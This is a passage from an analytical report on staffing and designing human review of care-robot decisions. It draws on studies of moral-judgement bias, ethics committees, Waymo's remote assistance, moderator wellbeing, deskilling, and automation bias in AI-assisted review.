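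In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) then looked for conditions that would shrink the effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant rated two ways of saving five people from a runaway boxcar, on a seven-point scale from extremely good to extremely bad. In one, someone diverts the boxcar onto a side track, where it kills one person. In the other, someone either pushes a hiker into its path or pulls a lever that drops a person there.

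Among all participants who saw the diversion and the push, 24% rated them equally when the diversion came first and 45% when the push came first. The order affected philosophy professors who specialised in ethics at least as much, with 26% rating their two cases equally when the diversion came first and 56% when it came second. Half of all participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering and were asked to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. They took about twice as long to answer, but the order affected them just as much.

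Wording had an even larger effect. Participants chose between a programme that would certainly save some of the people threatened by a disaster and a gamble that might save all or none. Among the philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when the options were described by how many people would die, compared with 32% when they were described by how many would be saved. The figures for the other academics were 83% and 43%.

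Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested five framing effects on moral philosophers and laypeople. Overall, framing influenced both groups, with no statistically significant difference between them. The philosophers seemed to resist one simple change of wording, from "saved" to "killed", in a story about diverting a shark from five swimmers towards a fisherman. But Wiegmann later acknowledged that this result would not be statistically significant after a correction for testing several effects at once.

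In *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?*, Kauppinen defends the ethicists by arguing that expertise with thought experiments involves considering a case in its theoretical context, so quick answers to isolated stories do not reveal that expertise. Lohmar's argument is also about people who spend weeks on a question, read what others have written and defend their answer to colleagues, whereas participants in the 2015 experiment typically spent 30 to 90 seconds on each case.

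Neither reply supports using ethicists at a review desk, where they would work alone and quickly, much as the participants did. The operator would probably gain more by having ethicists help draft the written standard, because they would have time to think and other people to criticise their drafts. This is a judgement, since no experiment has compared standards written with and without ethicists.

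Based on these findings, the operator could also test applicants, whatever their training, by giving them the same refusal twice, some weeks apart, described once as "kept the resident safe indoors" and once as "stopped the resident from going out". An applicant whose verdict changes with the description will probably judge real cases inconsistently too.

### Hospital ethics committees as a precedent

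Hospitals have used mixed panels for hard moral cases since the 1970s. In most countries these committees only advise, but a 1996 Israeli law gives them binding authority over some questions, such as whether to treat a competent patient who refuses care or whether to withhold information from a patient. On these questions an Israeli committee can overrule the people in charge of a case, as a reviewer must be able to overrule a robot.

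*From statutory mandate to institutional integration* (Paz, Peled-Raz and colleagues, 2026) describes a committee whose membership is set by law. The chair is a lawyer qualified to be a district court judge. The other members are two specialist physicians, a nurse, a psychologist or social worker, and a representative of the public or a religious community. The law ensures that the committee includes people who know the clinical setting and legal rules, but it reserves no seat for a trained ethicist or a patient.

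Their analysis of a 2022–2023 government survey, which 52 of 73 institutions answered, shows that even a well-designed panel may do little. About 90% of hospitals had a committee, up from 71% in 2015. But among 42 institutions with data for 2019–2021, 26 averaged no more than one committee meeting a year, and 13 held none in three years. Low activity was more common in small hospitals and in geriatric or rehabilitation hospitals, which are the most like nursing homes. A care-robot operator's panel will probably sit idle if it waits for staff to bring it cases.

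The survey also found that 55% of committee members had received no ethics training. Paz and colleagues link trained members to more active committees, but the estimates in their main statistical models are too imprecise to rule out that training makes no difference. The link might also exist because busy hospitals are more likely to train people. And a committee's level of activity does not measure how well it decides.

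There is little evidence anywhere on the quality of review committees. *Evaluating the effectiveness of clinical ethics committees* (Crico, Sanchini and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 29 studies and found no standard tool for measuring how well the committees work. A third of the studies used satisfaction as an indicator, and nearly all of those reported favourable views. Some studies also reported changes in treatment or less moral distress among staff. But researchers usually asked physicians or committee members, and a doctor may be grateful for advice that the patient considers wrong. Only three of the 29 studies asked patients or families.

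The precedent shows that hospitals can assemble people with different kinds of knowledge and give them real power over a few serious cases. It offers no evidence that such panels make better decisions than a good doctor or nurse. An operator that copies the model should at least ask the residents, which most of the studies did not do.

### How the choice of panel changes the verdict

Suppose that 70% of nurses would uphold a robot's refusal to serve a second glass of wine, but only 30% of residents would. If each case goes to three people who judge independently, and the majority decides, the outcome depends heavily on who they are:

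| Panel | Chance that it upholds the refusal |
|---|---|
| Three nurses | 78% |
| Two nurses and one resident | 62% |
| One nurse and two residents | 38% |
| Three residents | 22% |

The verdict can change depending on who is on these panels, even if every reviewer is careful and unbiased. Other ways of combining verdicts would give different figures, but the choice of reviewers would still matter.

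Robohub's *Should a home robot follow what the mom says?* (2021) describes a household robot judged in a 2021 competition for ethical robot design. The robot put physical safety first and followed the mother's priorities. For example, it would not deliver alcohol while she was out. An expert judge asked what would happen if she was drunk and made the wrong decision. In an online poll of 172 people, about 60% disliked the assumption that her intentions and choices are always good, and more respondents seemed to value privacy than physical safety. A panel drawn from those respondents might have asked for a different robot. However, they were not a representative sample, and they gave opinions on a design rather than judging individual decisions.

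A panel that represents the whole population can still leave out the people its decisions affect. If one adult in 100 lives in a nursing home, a randomly drawn panel of 12 has an 89% chance of including no resident. Reserving seats for residents solves this but leaves open who can speak for those with advanced dementia. Relatives know them well, but a daughter worried about a fall may accept restrictions that her father would have hated. Residents may also want opposite rules for a shared room if one likes quiet evenings and another likes loud music.

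*Jury Learning* (2022), by Mitchell Gordon and colleagues, introduced a machine learning method that makes the choice of reviewers explicit, using toxic online comments as its example. A model learns from comments that many people have labelled, along with some information about those people, and predicts how each of them would label a new comment. The designer then specifies a jury, for instance one in which half the members are women or Black people, who are frequent targets of harassment. The system picks matching people from the data, predicts their individual verdicts and combines them. When practitioners composed juries, the results differed from those of an ordinary classifier for 14% of the comments.

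An operator could use the same method to find out which refusals depend on who judges them, and send those to a real, mixed panel. The simulated jury cannot replace that panel, because its members are predictions based on past answers and cannot ask the resident anything or notice that her circumstances have changed. If few residents contributed labels, the predictions for residents will also be poor. The designer still has to decide who belongs on the jury.

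Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that designers still make moral choices when they combine the opinions of a group. The designers have to decide who has a say, how to elicit and measure people's views, and which procedure to use to combine them. Many designers hope aggregation will let them avoid taking sides where people disagree about morality, but it moves the moral problem into these decisions, where it often goes unnoticed.

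The rule a system follows can settle much of a moral decision. For example, a system that moderates social media might have to decide whether to remove "Napalm Girl", a famous photograph of a naked child in the Vietnam War. If the rule puts preserving history first, the system is only permitted to leave the picture up. If the rule adds up points for each option and permits any option with a positive total, it may also permit removal.

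According to Baum and Slavkovik, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) take the opposing view that social choice theory, the study of how groups can combine individual preferences, should guide these decisions. Designers can use the theory to establish which properties a voting rule has, such as whether it treats all voters alike or lets a majority always override a minority. They can then choose a rule for reasons that others can examine.

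This is a good answer to the charge that the moral choice is hidden, but it does not remove the choice. A proof that a rule treats every voter alike does not settle whether a resident's view of her own evening should count for more than a nurse's. The operator should therefore publish who sits on its panels, why it chose them and what question they answer, because the same people may give different answers to "Should the robot have refused?" and "Would you want to be refused?"

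### What training achieves

The EU's AI Act requires competent overseers, but most training covers how the system works and what procedure to follow. Crafa and Scantamburlo (2025), in *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems*, tried to train moral judgement. Their "moral exercises" draw on how early monastic communities made decisions together. Working alone, participants study a specific AI application, write down its risks and choose the recommendation that matters most to them. They then sit in a circle and take turns reading their answers aloud, without comment, while the others take notes. Everyone then picks someone else's recommendation, and in the full version small groups agree on a shortlist.

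Crafa and Scantamburlo ran three pilots in 2024. In one, 13 employees of an Italian company spent half a day on an AI assistant that the company was developing. The other two, one with 20 researchers and one with 15 students, were 90-minute versions about AI tutors. The employees rated the activity 4.8 out of 5 for usefulness and 4.2 for stimulating ethical reflection, and the company used their recommendations in developing the assistant. One student would have put sustainability first if working alone, but the group settled on shared concerns such as data privacy.

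The pilots had no control group and did not test whether participants became better at finding wrong decisions. The researchers moderated the sessions, and only the employees filled in the questionnaire. The exercises can get people to listen and to name concerns, but their effect on verification is unknown. An operator could measure it by having half of its reviewers do the exercises, then giving all of them the same past cases with known errors of fact or rule. It could then compare the two groups' hit rates and false alarm rates.

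The researchers in the second pilot tended to use stock phrases such as "checking for bias", while the employees, who discussed a tool that would affect their own work, wrote with more feeling. Nurses should therefore train on refusals from the homes where they work. The employees also tended to switch from English to Italian to express personal views, so a review team with several native languages may need to let members reason in their own.

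### Whether people are the better judges

Human review assumes that people have something to add to a machine's moral judgement. Wood and Rebera (2026) defend that assumption in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*. They argue that people can respond to a situation in ways that cannot be reduced to rules, and that engineers would probably have programmed these abilities into the machine already if they could be. But modern AI systems learn from examples, including patterns that nobody has put into words. A machine might therefore learn an ability that cannot be written down as rules, so the assumption needs evidence.

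In a 2024 study, *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues asked a representative sample of 299 US adults to rate moral evaluations without knowing whether a person or GPT-4, an OpenAI model, had written them. According to The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, participants tended to rate GPT-4's answers as more virtuous, intelligent, trustworthy and rational than the human ones.

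In the first study in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025), people rated a GPT model's moral explanations slightly above those of ordinary people. In the second, 900 participants rated advice on 50 dilemmas from "The Ethicist", a New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. According to the technology site The Decoder, they rated the advice of GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, as more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's. Ratings for nuance did not differ significantly.

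These ratings show that many readers find a machine's moral advice at least as convincing as a person's, which undermines any claim that the human answer is obviously better. The ratings do not show that the advice was right, because the studies had no independent standard of correctness. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that such findings should be treated with caution, given how difficult the questions sent to the column are.

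Readers may also have preferred answers that were better written. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a reply to Aharoni and colleagues, attributes the machine's advantage to style and notes that university undergraduates wrote the human answers. This objection is weaker against Dillion and colleagues because Appiah is a professional writer. But he also writes his column to interest a newspaper's readers, and one columnist does not represent all ethicists.

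Two papers from 2026 examine how people perceive such advice. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (March) links trust to both the quality of the advice and whether readers know its source. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* (September) notes that sophisticated language may make a model seem more intelligent. A reviewer who reads a robot's fluent explanation before forming a view may be persuaded by it even when the robot is wrong.

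Written dilemmas also leave out part of a reviewer's job, because the writer has already picked out the facts that matter. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) tested that part separately, comparing six leading language models with laypeople and professional philosophers. The models generally did better than the laypeople on standard moral stories, but several did significantly worse than people when the researchers mixed the morally relevant details with irrelevant ones. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the gap may have narrowed or closed. The experiment is still closer to a reviewer's job than rating finished advice is.

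None of these experiments gave people information the machine lacked, such as what a nurse learns by asking the resident why she wants to go to the chapel. The studies of written advice give little reason to expect reviewers without such information to judge better than the robot. Before recruiting, the operator should have several nurses and a current AI model judge the same sample of past refusals, first from the log alone and then with the nurses free to visit the home. If the visits rarely change a nurse's verdict, the operator may be hiring people for knowledge they have no chance to use.

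## How many reviewers are needed and what the work costs them

The number of reviewers an operator needs depends on how many decisions it refers for review, how many people judge each case and how long they take. A nurse who visits a resident before ruling on a robot's refusal has more information than one who only reads the log, but she can review far fewer cases in a day.

If the robots in the invented fleet refer 0.5% of their two million daily decisions, the reviewers receive 10,000 cases a day. If three people each spend four minutes on every case, the work takes 2,000 hours. The operator counts on five hours of judging in each eight-hour shift and leaves the rest for breaks, handovers and paperwork, so it needs 400 people on duty every day.

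To fill 400 shifts a day, a review team has to employ about 670 reviewers, because the robots work every day of the year. The team has 146,000 shifts to fill each year, and a reviewer who works five days a week and misses 42 working days a year through holidays and sickness works about 218 of them.

In general, the number of people on duty is *D* × *r* × *k* × *m* / (60 × *s*), where *D* is the number of decisions a day, *r* the referral rate, *k* the number of reviewers per case, *m* the minutes each of them takes and *s* the productive hours in a shift. With three reviewers per case, the operator would have to employ roughly these numbers:

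| Referral rate | Cases a day | At 2 minutes | At 4 minutes | At 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2,000 | 70 | 130 | 330 |
| 0.5% | 10,000 | 330 | 670 | 1,670 |
| 2% | 40,000 | 1,340 | 2,680 | 6,700 |

A rule about which decisions to refer therefore also affects how many people the operator must hire. Suppose the operator requires a nurse's approval for every refusal, and 5% of the robots' decisions are refusals. If three reviewers spend four minutes each on every refusal, the operator would need 6,700 employees, or one for every three robots. The random sample of 2,000 decisions a day takes only about 45 employees if one person checks each decision for four minutes.

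If an employee costs €45,000 a year, 670 of them cost about €30 million, or €1,500 per robot. Each case then costs about €8, four times the €2 assumed earlier for a review. If wrongly refusing someone wine does €20 of harm, a robot should refer the refusal to reviewers only when the chance of error is above about 40%, even if the reviewers never make mistakes. Three reviewers are hard to justify for such a minor case. If the operator sends 1,000 grave cases a day to three people and the other 9,000 to one, it needs about 270 employees instead of 670.

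The easiest way to save money is to give reviewers less time per case. Allowing two minutes instead of four halves the payroll, but the damage to the quality of decisions doesn't appear in the accounts because hurried reviewers still produce a verdict on every case.

### Decisions that cannot wait

These sums assume that cases can wait until a reviewer is free. A resident standing at the garden door in her nightdress cannot wait long. For live decisions, the operator needs to know how many reviewers will be busy at the same time.

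According to Little's law, the average number of reviewers busy at once equals the number of requests per minute multiplied by the minutes each request takes. Suppose the robots send 10 urgent requests a minute between six and nine in the evening, and each takes one reviewer three minutes. On average, 30 reviewers are busy during those hours.

A team of exactly 30 would not be enough. Requests come in bunches, and reviewers who are idle one minute cannot use that time to answer requests that arrive the next, so the queue would keep growing. Erlang C, a standard queueing formula, shows how much extra reviewers would help. It assumes that requests arrive independently and that most are quick to answer while a few take much longer.

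| Reviewers on duty | Share of their time spent on cases | Requests that have to wait | Average wait for those requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 97% | 80% | 3 minutes |
| 33 | 91% | 49% | 1 minute |
| 40 | 75% | 6% | 18 seconds |

With 40 people on duty, ten are idle at any given moment. Their availability keeps waits short, but a manager who looks only at the payroll will want to cut them.

Large teams need proportionally fewer spare reviewers. If the operator split the evening's requests among ten regional teams, each would have three busy reviewers on average and would need seven on duty to keep waits about as rare. The operator would then need 70 people instead of 40. But a regional nurse is more likely to know the home, so the operator has to weigh that knowledge against needing 30 extra people every evening.

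A team with enough spare reviewers for a normal evening does not have enough for an emergency. Suppose a storm cuts the power in one region and requests rise from 10 to 30 a minute. Forty reviewers can answer about 13 a minute. After half an hour, about 500 requests are waiting, and a robot that sends a request then will wait almost 40 minutes for an answer.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer in advance, by level of risk. Above that load, the system must slow down, pause its low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. A nursing home cannot pause its residents' care, but its robots could stop taking on optional tasks that generate referrals. The robots also need instructions, agreed in advance, for what to do when nobody answers a request in time.

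### Waymo's remote assistants

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has a real team of this kind. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any given time as of 17 February 2026. The company then had 3,000 vehicles, about 43 for each agent on duty, and gave more than 400,000 rides a week.

When a Waymo car meets an ambiguous situation, it sends a request to an agent certified for that type of request. The agent answers and then returns to a shared pool; agents do not watch the cars. The car decides whether to use the advice. Waymo wrote in a letter to Senator Edward Markey (2026) that an answer takes seconds on average and that the cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent replies. About half the agents work in the Philippines. The rest work in Arizona and Michigan, including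 all of the senior team that handles collisions, the police and other complex events.

Waymo forecasts demand by city and time of day and staggers its shifts, which overlap by an hour. Its fleet had grown to 4,000 vehicles by October 2026, and DiMauro (2026) reports in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* that the company wants 20,000 by the end of 2027. At February's ratio, a fleet of that size would need about 470 agents on duty at once, though Waymo expects requests per mile to keep falling as the software improves.

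On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened nearly a third of San Francisco and sent the team a surge of requests that an average could not predict. Waymo's cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask an agent to confirm that it is safe to go. In its filing to the California regulator, Waymo says that a car waits until an agent has dealt with its request, and that 829 vehicles operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but the spike in requests caused a backlog, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. The company eventually suspended the service.

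Emergency workers also had to wait for Waymo's staff. San Francisco's dispatchers called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times, and in at least one case emergency personnel spent 53 minutes on hold, KTVU reported in *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. The city's filing cites three events in which driverless cars directly affected the fire department's response.

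Little's law shows why the requests piled up. If each answer takes 30 seconds, 70 agents who do nothing else can give at most 140 a minute, and those agents also serve every other city. One power cut can make hundreds of cars send the same request at once. Waymo responded mainly by reducing the number of requests, so that people still make the decision but make it once for the whole fleet. According to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), a company manager told a city hearing that Waymo can now send instructions to the whole fleet during a regional outage, so cars at dark traffic lights "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance".

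An operator of care robots should expect similar surges from heatwaves, flu outbreaks and failed lifts, and can write instructions for them in advance. It can also copy Zoox, another robotaxi company, which told the senator that it monitors its staff's workload and runs fewer vehicles when the workload gets too high.

### What outsiders can learn about such a team

Senator Edward J. Markey wrote to seven self-driving vehicle companies, and his office published its findings in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). All seven refused to disclose how often their staff help the vehicles. Waymo was the only company with agents abroad, and the only one where a substantial share of agents had no US driving licence. Signal delays between vehicle and agent varied widely, and there is no federal standard for what delay is safe. Every company said its cars would ignore dangerous advice, but a federal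 investigation cast doubt on that claim.

The refusal to disclose how often staff help is the most serious of these for anyone assessing a review team. Nobody outside the company can work out whether 70 people are enough without knowing the number of requests and how long each one takes. Waymo considers these figures trade secrets. A nursing home that hires a review service should require the contract to include both numbers.

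The finding about delays seems weaker. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad, while an agent takes seconds to read the scene and respond. Waymo's agents also do not steer the cars remotely, a task in which a tenth of a second matters a great deal.

The investigation concerned an incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates crashes, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A school bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered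 "No", and the car drove past the bus while the arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. There was no crash, and the NTSB had not yet determined the cause of the incident.

The car's initial decision was correct, but a human agent's answer reversed it. The agent worked in Michigan, so the use of staff abroad does not explain the error. The car could have rejected the advice, but it had requested help precisely because its system was uncertain about the signals. A robot that consults a nurse about a resident's medication would be in the same position, and the operator should not rely on it to detect the nurse's mistakes.

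Most of what Waymo's agents do has little moral content, such as checking whether a car is clean or occupied, or suggesting a way around an obstacle. Passing a school bus and handling the aftermath of a collision are moral matters. Passing the bus saves a few seconds but risks harming children. After a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, who reported minor injuries, a remote agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to another NTSB account. Waymo is therefore a useful precedent for staffing a live team, but it offers little evidence about how well such a team would handle disputed value judgements all day.

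### What the work does to moderators and labellers

Content moderators, who decide whether online posts break a platform's rules, are the largest workforce judging material flagged by machines. Data labellers, who mark the examples from which AI systems learn, do similar work. Many of these workers are employed by contractors in low-wage countries and have targets for the number of items they handle.

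In January 2023, Time magazine reported that workers at the contractor Sama in Kenya had labelled passages about child sexual abuse, murder and torture so that OpenAI could build a filter for such text. They took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour. Three of them told the magazine that they were expected to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, which leaves two to four minutes for each. Sama disputed this and said the number was 70.

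The schedule for reviewing the care robots' decisions may be no easier. A reviewer who spends four minutes on each case for five hours judges 75 cases a shift. Most will be about minor matters such as wine and curtains, but some will contain recordings of a fall, an assault or a death.

*Content Moderator Mental Health, Secondary Trauma, and Well-being* (Spence et al., 2024) surveyed content moderators and found moderate to severe psychological distress in more than a quarter of them. Those who saw distressing material more often reported more distress and more secondary trauma, which is the set of symptoms people can develop from exposure to other people's trauma. The link was weaker among moderators who had supportive colleagues and heard that their work mattered. Because the survey was done at a single point in time, it cannot prove that the material caused the distress, but the rise in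 distress with exposure suggests that it did.

Moderators have also gone to court. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a claim by moderators in the United States. In Kenya, former moderators sued Facebook's parent company Meta and the contractor Sama, and doctors diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 of them, according to medical reports filed in December 2024. These claimants had volunteered for assessment, so the figure can't be used to estimate how common the disorder is among moderators in general. It does show that a company can face a large potential liability for work it outsources. In April 2025, unions from several countries formed a global alliance of content moderators, which campaigns for living wages, realistic quotas and mental health support.

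An operator can estimate reviewers' exposure to disturbing material before it hires anyone. If 1% of the 10,000 daily cases are disturbing and three people judge each one, reviewers watch such material 300 times a day. With 400 people on duty, each watches less than one disturbing case a day on average. If a specialist team of ten handles them all, each member watches 30 a day. Specialists may be better at these cases and can receive better support, but the survey suggests that concentrating the exposure is dangerous. The operator could instead rotate people through the specialist team, or give reviewers a written description first and show the recording only if the verdict depends on it.

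### Designing a job that people can stand

Dull cases wear people down, as disturbing ones do. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked 12 psychologists and computer scientists with grading experience to oversee an AI system that marked student tests. The participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each.

Most participants began by marking every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the machine's, but they soon found this inefficient and frustrating. Some felt bored, tired or useless. One participant looked for answers that had received too many points and felt bad about taking marks away from students. Another looked for students whom the machine might have failed by mistake, and enjoyed the work more than the rest of the group did. This suggests telling nurses whom a review protects as well as how many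 cases remain.

Faas and colleagues combined what the participants asked for with a model from organisational psychology called SMART. According to the model, good work is stimulating, lets people master it, gives them autonomy, connects them with others and makes tolerable demands. For the review desk, that could mean the following:

| Quality of the work | What the operator could do |
|---|---|
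| Stimulating | Mix types of case, so that nobody spends a shift on wine refusals |
| Mastery | Tell reviewers what the robots tend to get wrong, and what happened after an override |
| Autonomy | Let reviewers choose the order of cases that can wait, and set a hard one aside for later |
| Connection | Give them time to discuss odd cases with colleagues, and contact with the homes |
| Tolerable demands | Limit the load, and remind people to take breaks |

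Some of these wishes conflict with verification. Two of the four groups left out buttons for accepting or rejecting individual tests so that overseers would not feel obliged to mark them all again. That suits reviewers who look for patterns in a sample, but a human in the loop needs those buttons. Participants also wanted to talk to the machine like a colleague, which Faas et al. warn may increase bias.

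The workshops were short, and nobody has tested whether a review desk designed this way catches more errors. The evidence for good work design comes mainly from older research on other jobs. But most of the measures are cheap, and an operator could introduce them in half its teams, then compare the share of errors caught, sick leave and resignations with the other half.

Driverless-vehicle companies set different hours for their remote staff. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, assigns 12-hour shifts and tells staff to leave their workstations during breaks. Tesla's agents typically do 7.5 hours of active work, with two 15-minute breaks and a half-hour lunch. If the care-robot reviewers worked for 7.5 hours instead of five, the operator would need about 267 people on duty rather than 400. None of the companies offers evidence that judgement holds up for that long. The work also differs,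 since remote truck staff wait for requests for help, while a nurse reviewing care-robot decisions would have a full queue.

Waymo measures its agents on correctness and handling time. It also lets them log out when tired, and the system immediately stops sending them requests. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, would keep the breaks but drop targets that reward speed, because such targets penalise scrutiny. Operators still need handling times to plan staffing, so they could record them for whole teams and leave them out of individual appraisals.

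### Losing the skill to judge

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation. As a machine takes over more of a task, its supervisors get less practice, which leaves them least prepared for the rare cases when they must step in. Mitchell and colleagues use the phrase "oversight degrades the overseer" to argue that the same is happening to people who oversee AI agents.

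One of the clearest measurements comes from four Polish medical centres that had introduced software to highlight possible growths in the bowel (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*). In examinations carried out without the software, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of cases before the centres adopted it and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could account for part of the fall.

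Spotting a growth is a perceptual task, and no comparable study has followed people who review moral decisions. Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on self-reports and on studies of people who write essays or software with AI, which is quite different from a nurse's review work. To the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, they reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent acts and a person is expected to authorise each step. Although the evidence is indirect, their argument applies with some force to nurses, because the operator hires them for knowledge they gained on the ward. A nurse who has spent three years reading refusals on a screen may no longer know what an ordinary evening in a nursing home is like, and one who starts at the review desk straight from training may never learn.

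As a remedy, Mitchell and colleagues propose regular practice without the machine and rotation between tasks. Reviewers for the care robots could spend one shift in ten in a nursing home, handling residents' requests in person. The operator would then need about 740 employees instead of 670. It could also have reviewers judge some cases before they see the robot's decision, and compare each person's verdicts from year to year. If those verdicts get worse while the robots improve, the reviewers need more time in the nursing home.

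## How a team should reach its verdict

A team's procedure can change its verdict, even when the reviewers and the facts stay the same. Suppose a robot refuses to bring a resident a second glass of wine because her chart lists a sedative. Three nurses review the refusal, and one of them knows that the resident's doctor cancelled the sedative last week. If all three read the robot's explanation first, they may never question the prescription. If the other two have already agreed aloud that the refusal was sensible, the nurse who knows about the cancellation may keep quiet. In either case, the team may uphold a refusal that was based on an outdated chart.

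### What the reviewer sees

Designers often attach an explanation to a machine's decision so that people can spot faulty reasoning. In experiments reported in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), explaining the AI's preferred answer made people more accurate when that answer was right but less accurate when it was wrong. This is a problem for reviewers, whose job is to catch wrong answers.

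Explanations work better when they are easy to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance on AI only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task. If the robot's explanation is "the chart lists a sedative, entered on 3 March", a nurse can check one line of the chart and ring the doctor. The nurse would have to think through the whole case to check "alcohol is not in her interest", and will be tempted to accept it instead.

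Easy checking may also explain a good result in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026). The reviewers checked whether requests for default judgments, which courts can grant when a defendant fails to respond, met a list of requirements. A reviewer can presumably check many of these by looking in the case file. The reviewers caught most of the AI assistant's mistakes, and together they and the assistant generally did better than either did alone.

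The screen could also show the case against the robot's decision. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people difficult questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The participants could question a chatbot that had answered three-quarters of them correctly. Half the participants first read AI-written arguments for both possible answers. This group was more accurate on the questions the chatbot had got wrong, but not significantly more accurate overall, and the benefit came from an exploratory analysis. Still, a short argument for the resident's wish takes little effort to add, and without it the nurse reads only the robot's side.

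Another option is to warn reviewers that the machine may be biased. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) had 48 Americans without special expertise decide whether to grant parole. The researchers built the candidates' profiles from real criminal records and balanced them so that race and sex did not predict who had reoffended. Each participant made 8 decisions alone, 16 with an AI recommendation, and 32 with a recommendation and a chart of the AI's racial bias. The researchers made the recommendations right half the time and generated the charts at random.

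| | Alone | With AI | With AI and bias chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per participant | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Overall accuracy | 60% | 59% | 60% |
| Average gap in accuracy between Black and white candidates | 27 points | 17 points | 11 points |
| Average gap in accuracy between men and women | 24 points | 17 points | 11 points |
| Gap expected from chance alone, without any bias | 27 points | 19 points | 14 points |

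Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made decisions fairer, but the growing number of decisions could account for the whole improvement. Someone who is right 60% of the time, whatever the candidate's race, will still do better on one set of four cases than on another by luck. The last row of the table, which is not from their paper, gives the average gap that luck produces: about 27 points with four cases per group, 19 with eight and 14 with sixteen. The measured gaps shrink in much the same way. The researchers had run a simulation beforehand and judged that the unequal numbers of cases would not matter. A repeat of the experiment should use the same number in every condition.

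The charts didn't significantly reduce how often participants agreed with the AI (57%, compared with 59% without them), and they lowered the software's usability score from 73 to 65 out of 100. A nurse would also struggle to apply such a warning, because she could know that the robots refuse women too often and still not know whether a robot was wrong to refuse a particular woman.

### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

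If the machine's answer sways people, the obvious remedy is to hide it until they have given their own answers. Researchers call this a "cognitive forcing" technique, meaning one that makes people stop and think when they make a decision.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such techniques on 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and had to find and replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion at once. Others had to answer first and could then revise, had to click a button to see the suggestion, or had to wait 30 seconds for it.

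When the AI named the wrong ingredient, people who saw its suggestion at once followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% under the forcing techniques. The experiment did not show that answering first worked better than clicking or waiting. The forced groups still found the right ingredient in only 27% of these meals, while people with no AI found it in 49%. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most, so an operator's reviewers will probably complain about them.

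Other results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* mentions a study of 373 people in which three forcing techniques failed to reduce the AI's influence on psychiatric judgements about the risk of violence. Judging first can also make people too stubborn. According to *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), experts who read X-rays before seeing the AI's advice were less likely to use it, even though the AI was more accurate than they were.

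In November 2026, npj Digital Medicine published *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, a randomised experiment by Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues on people who oversee a failing AI. Thirty physicians and 18 final-year medical students classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI. They were told that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. It correctly classified nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they listened. The others listened and gave a verdict, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own.

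Across both groups, accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Judging first did not help overall. In the last block, the people who had judged first scored 52%, barely better than guessing, while those who had seen the AI's answer first scored 65%. Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants said unprompted that the AI had become less reliable.

The doctors' first verdicts did not become significantly less accurate as the AI got worse. They could still tell a normal heart from an abnormal one, but they then changed correct answers to the AI's wrong ones. Their confidence in their own first verdicts fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led the doctors to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

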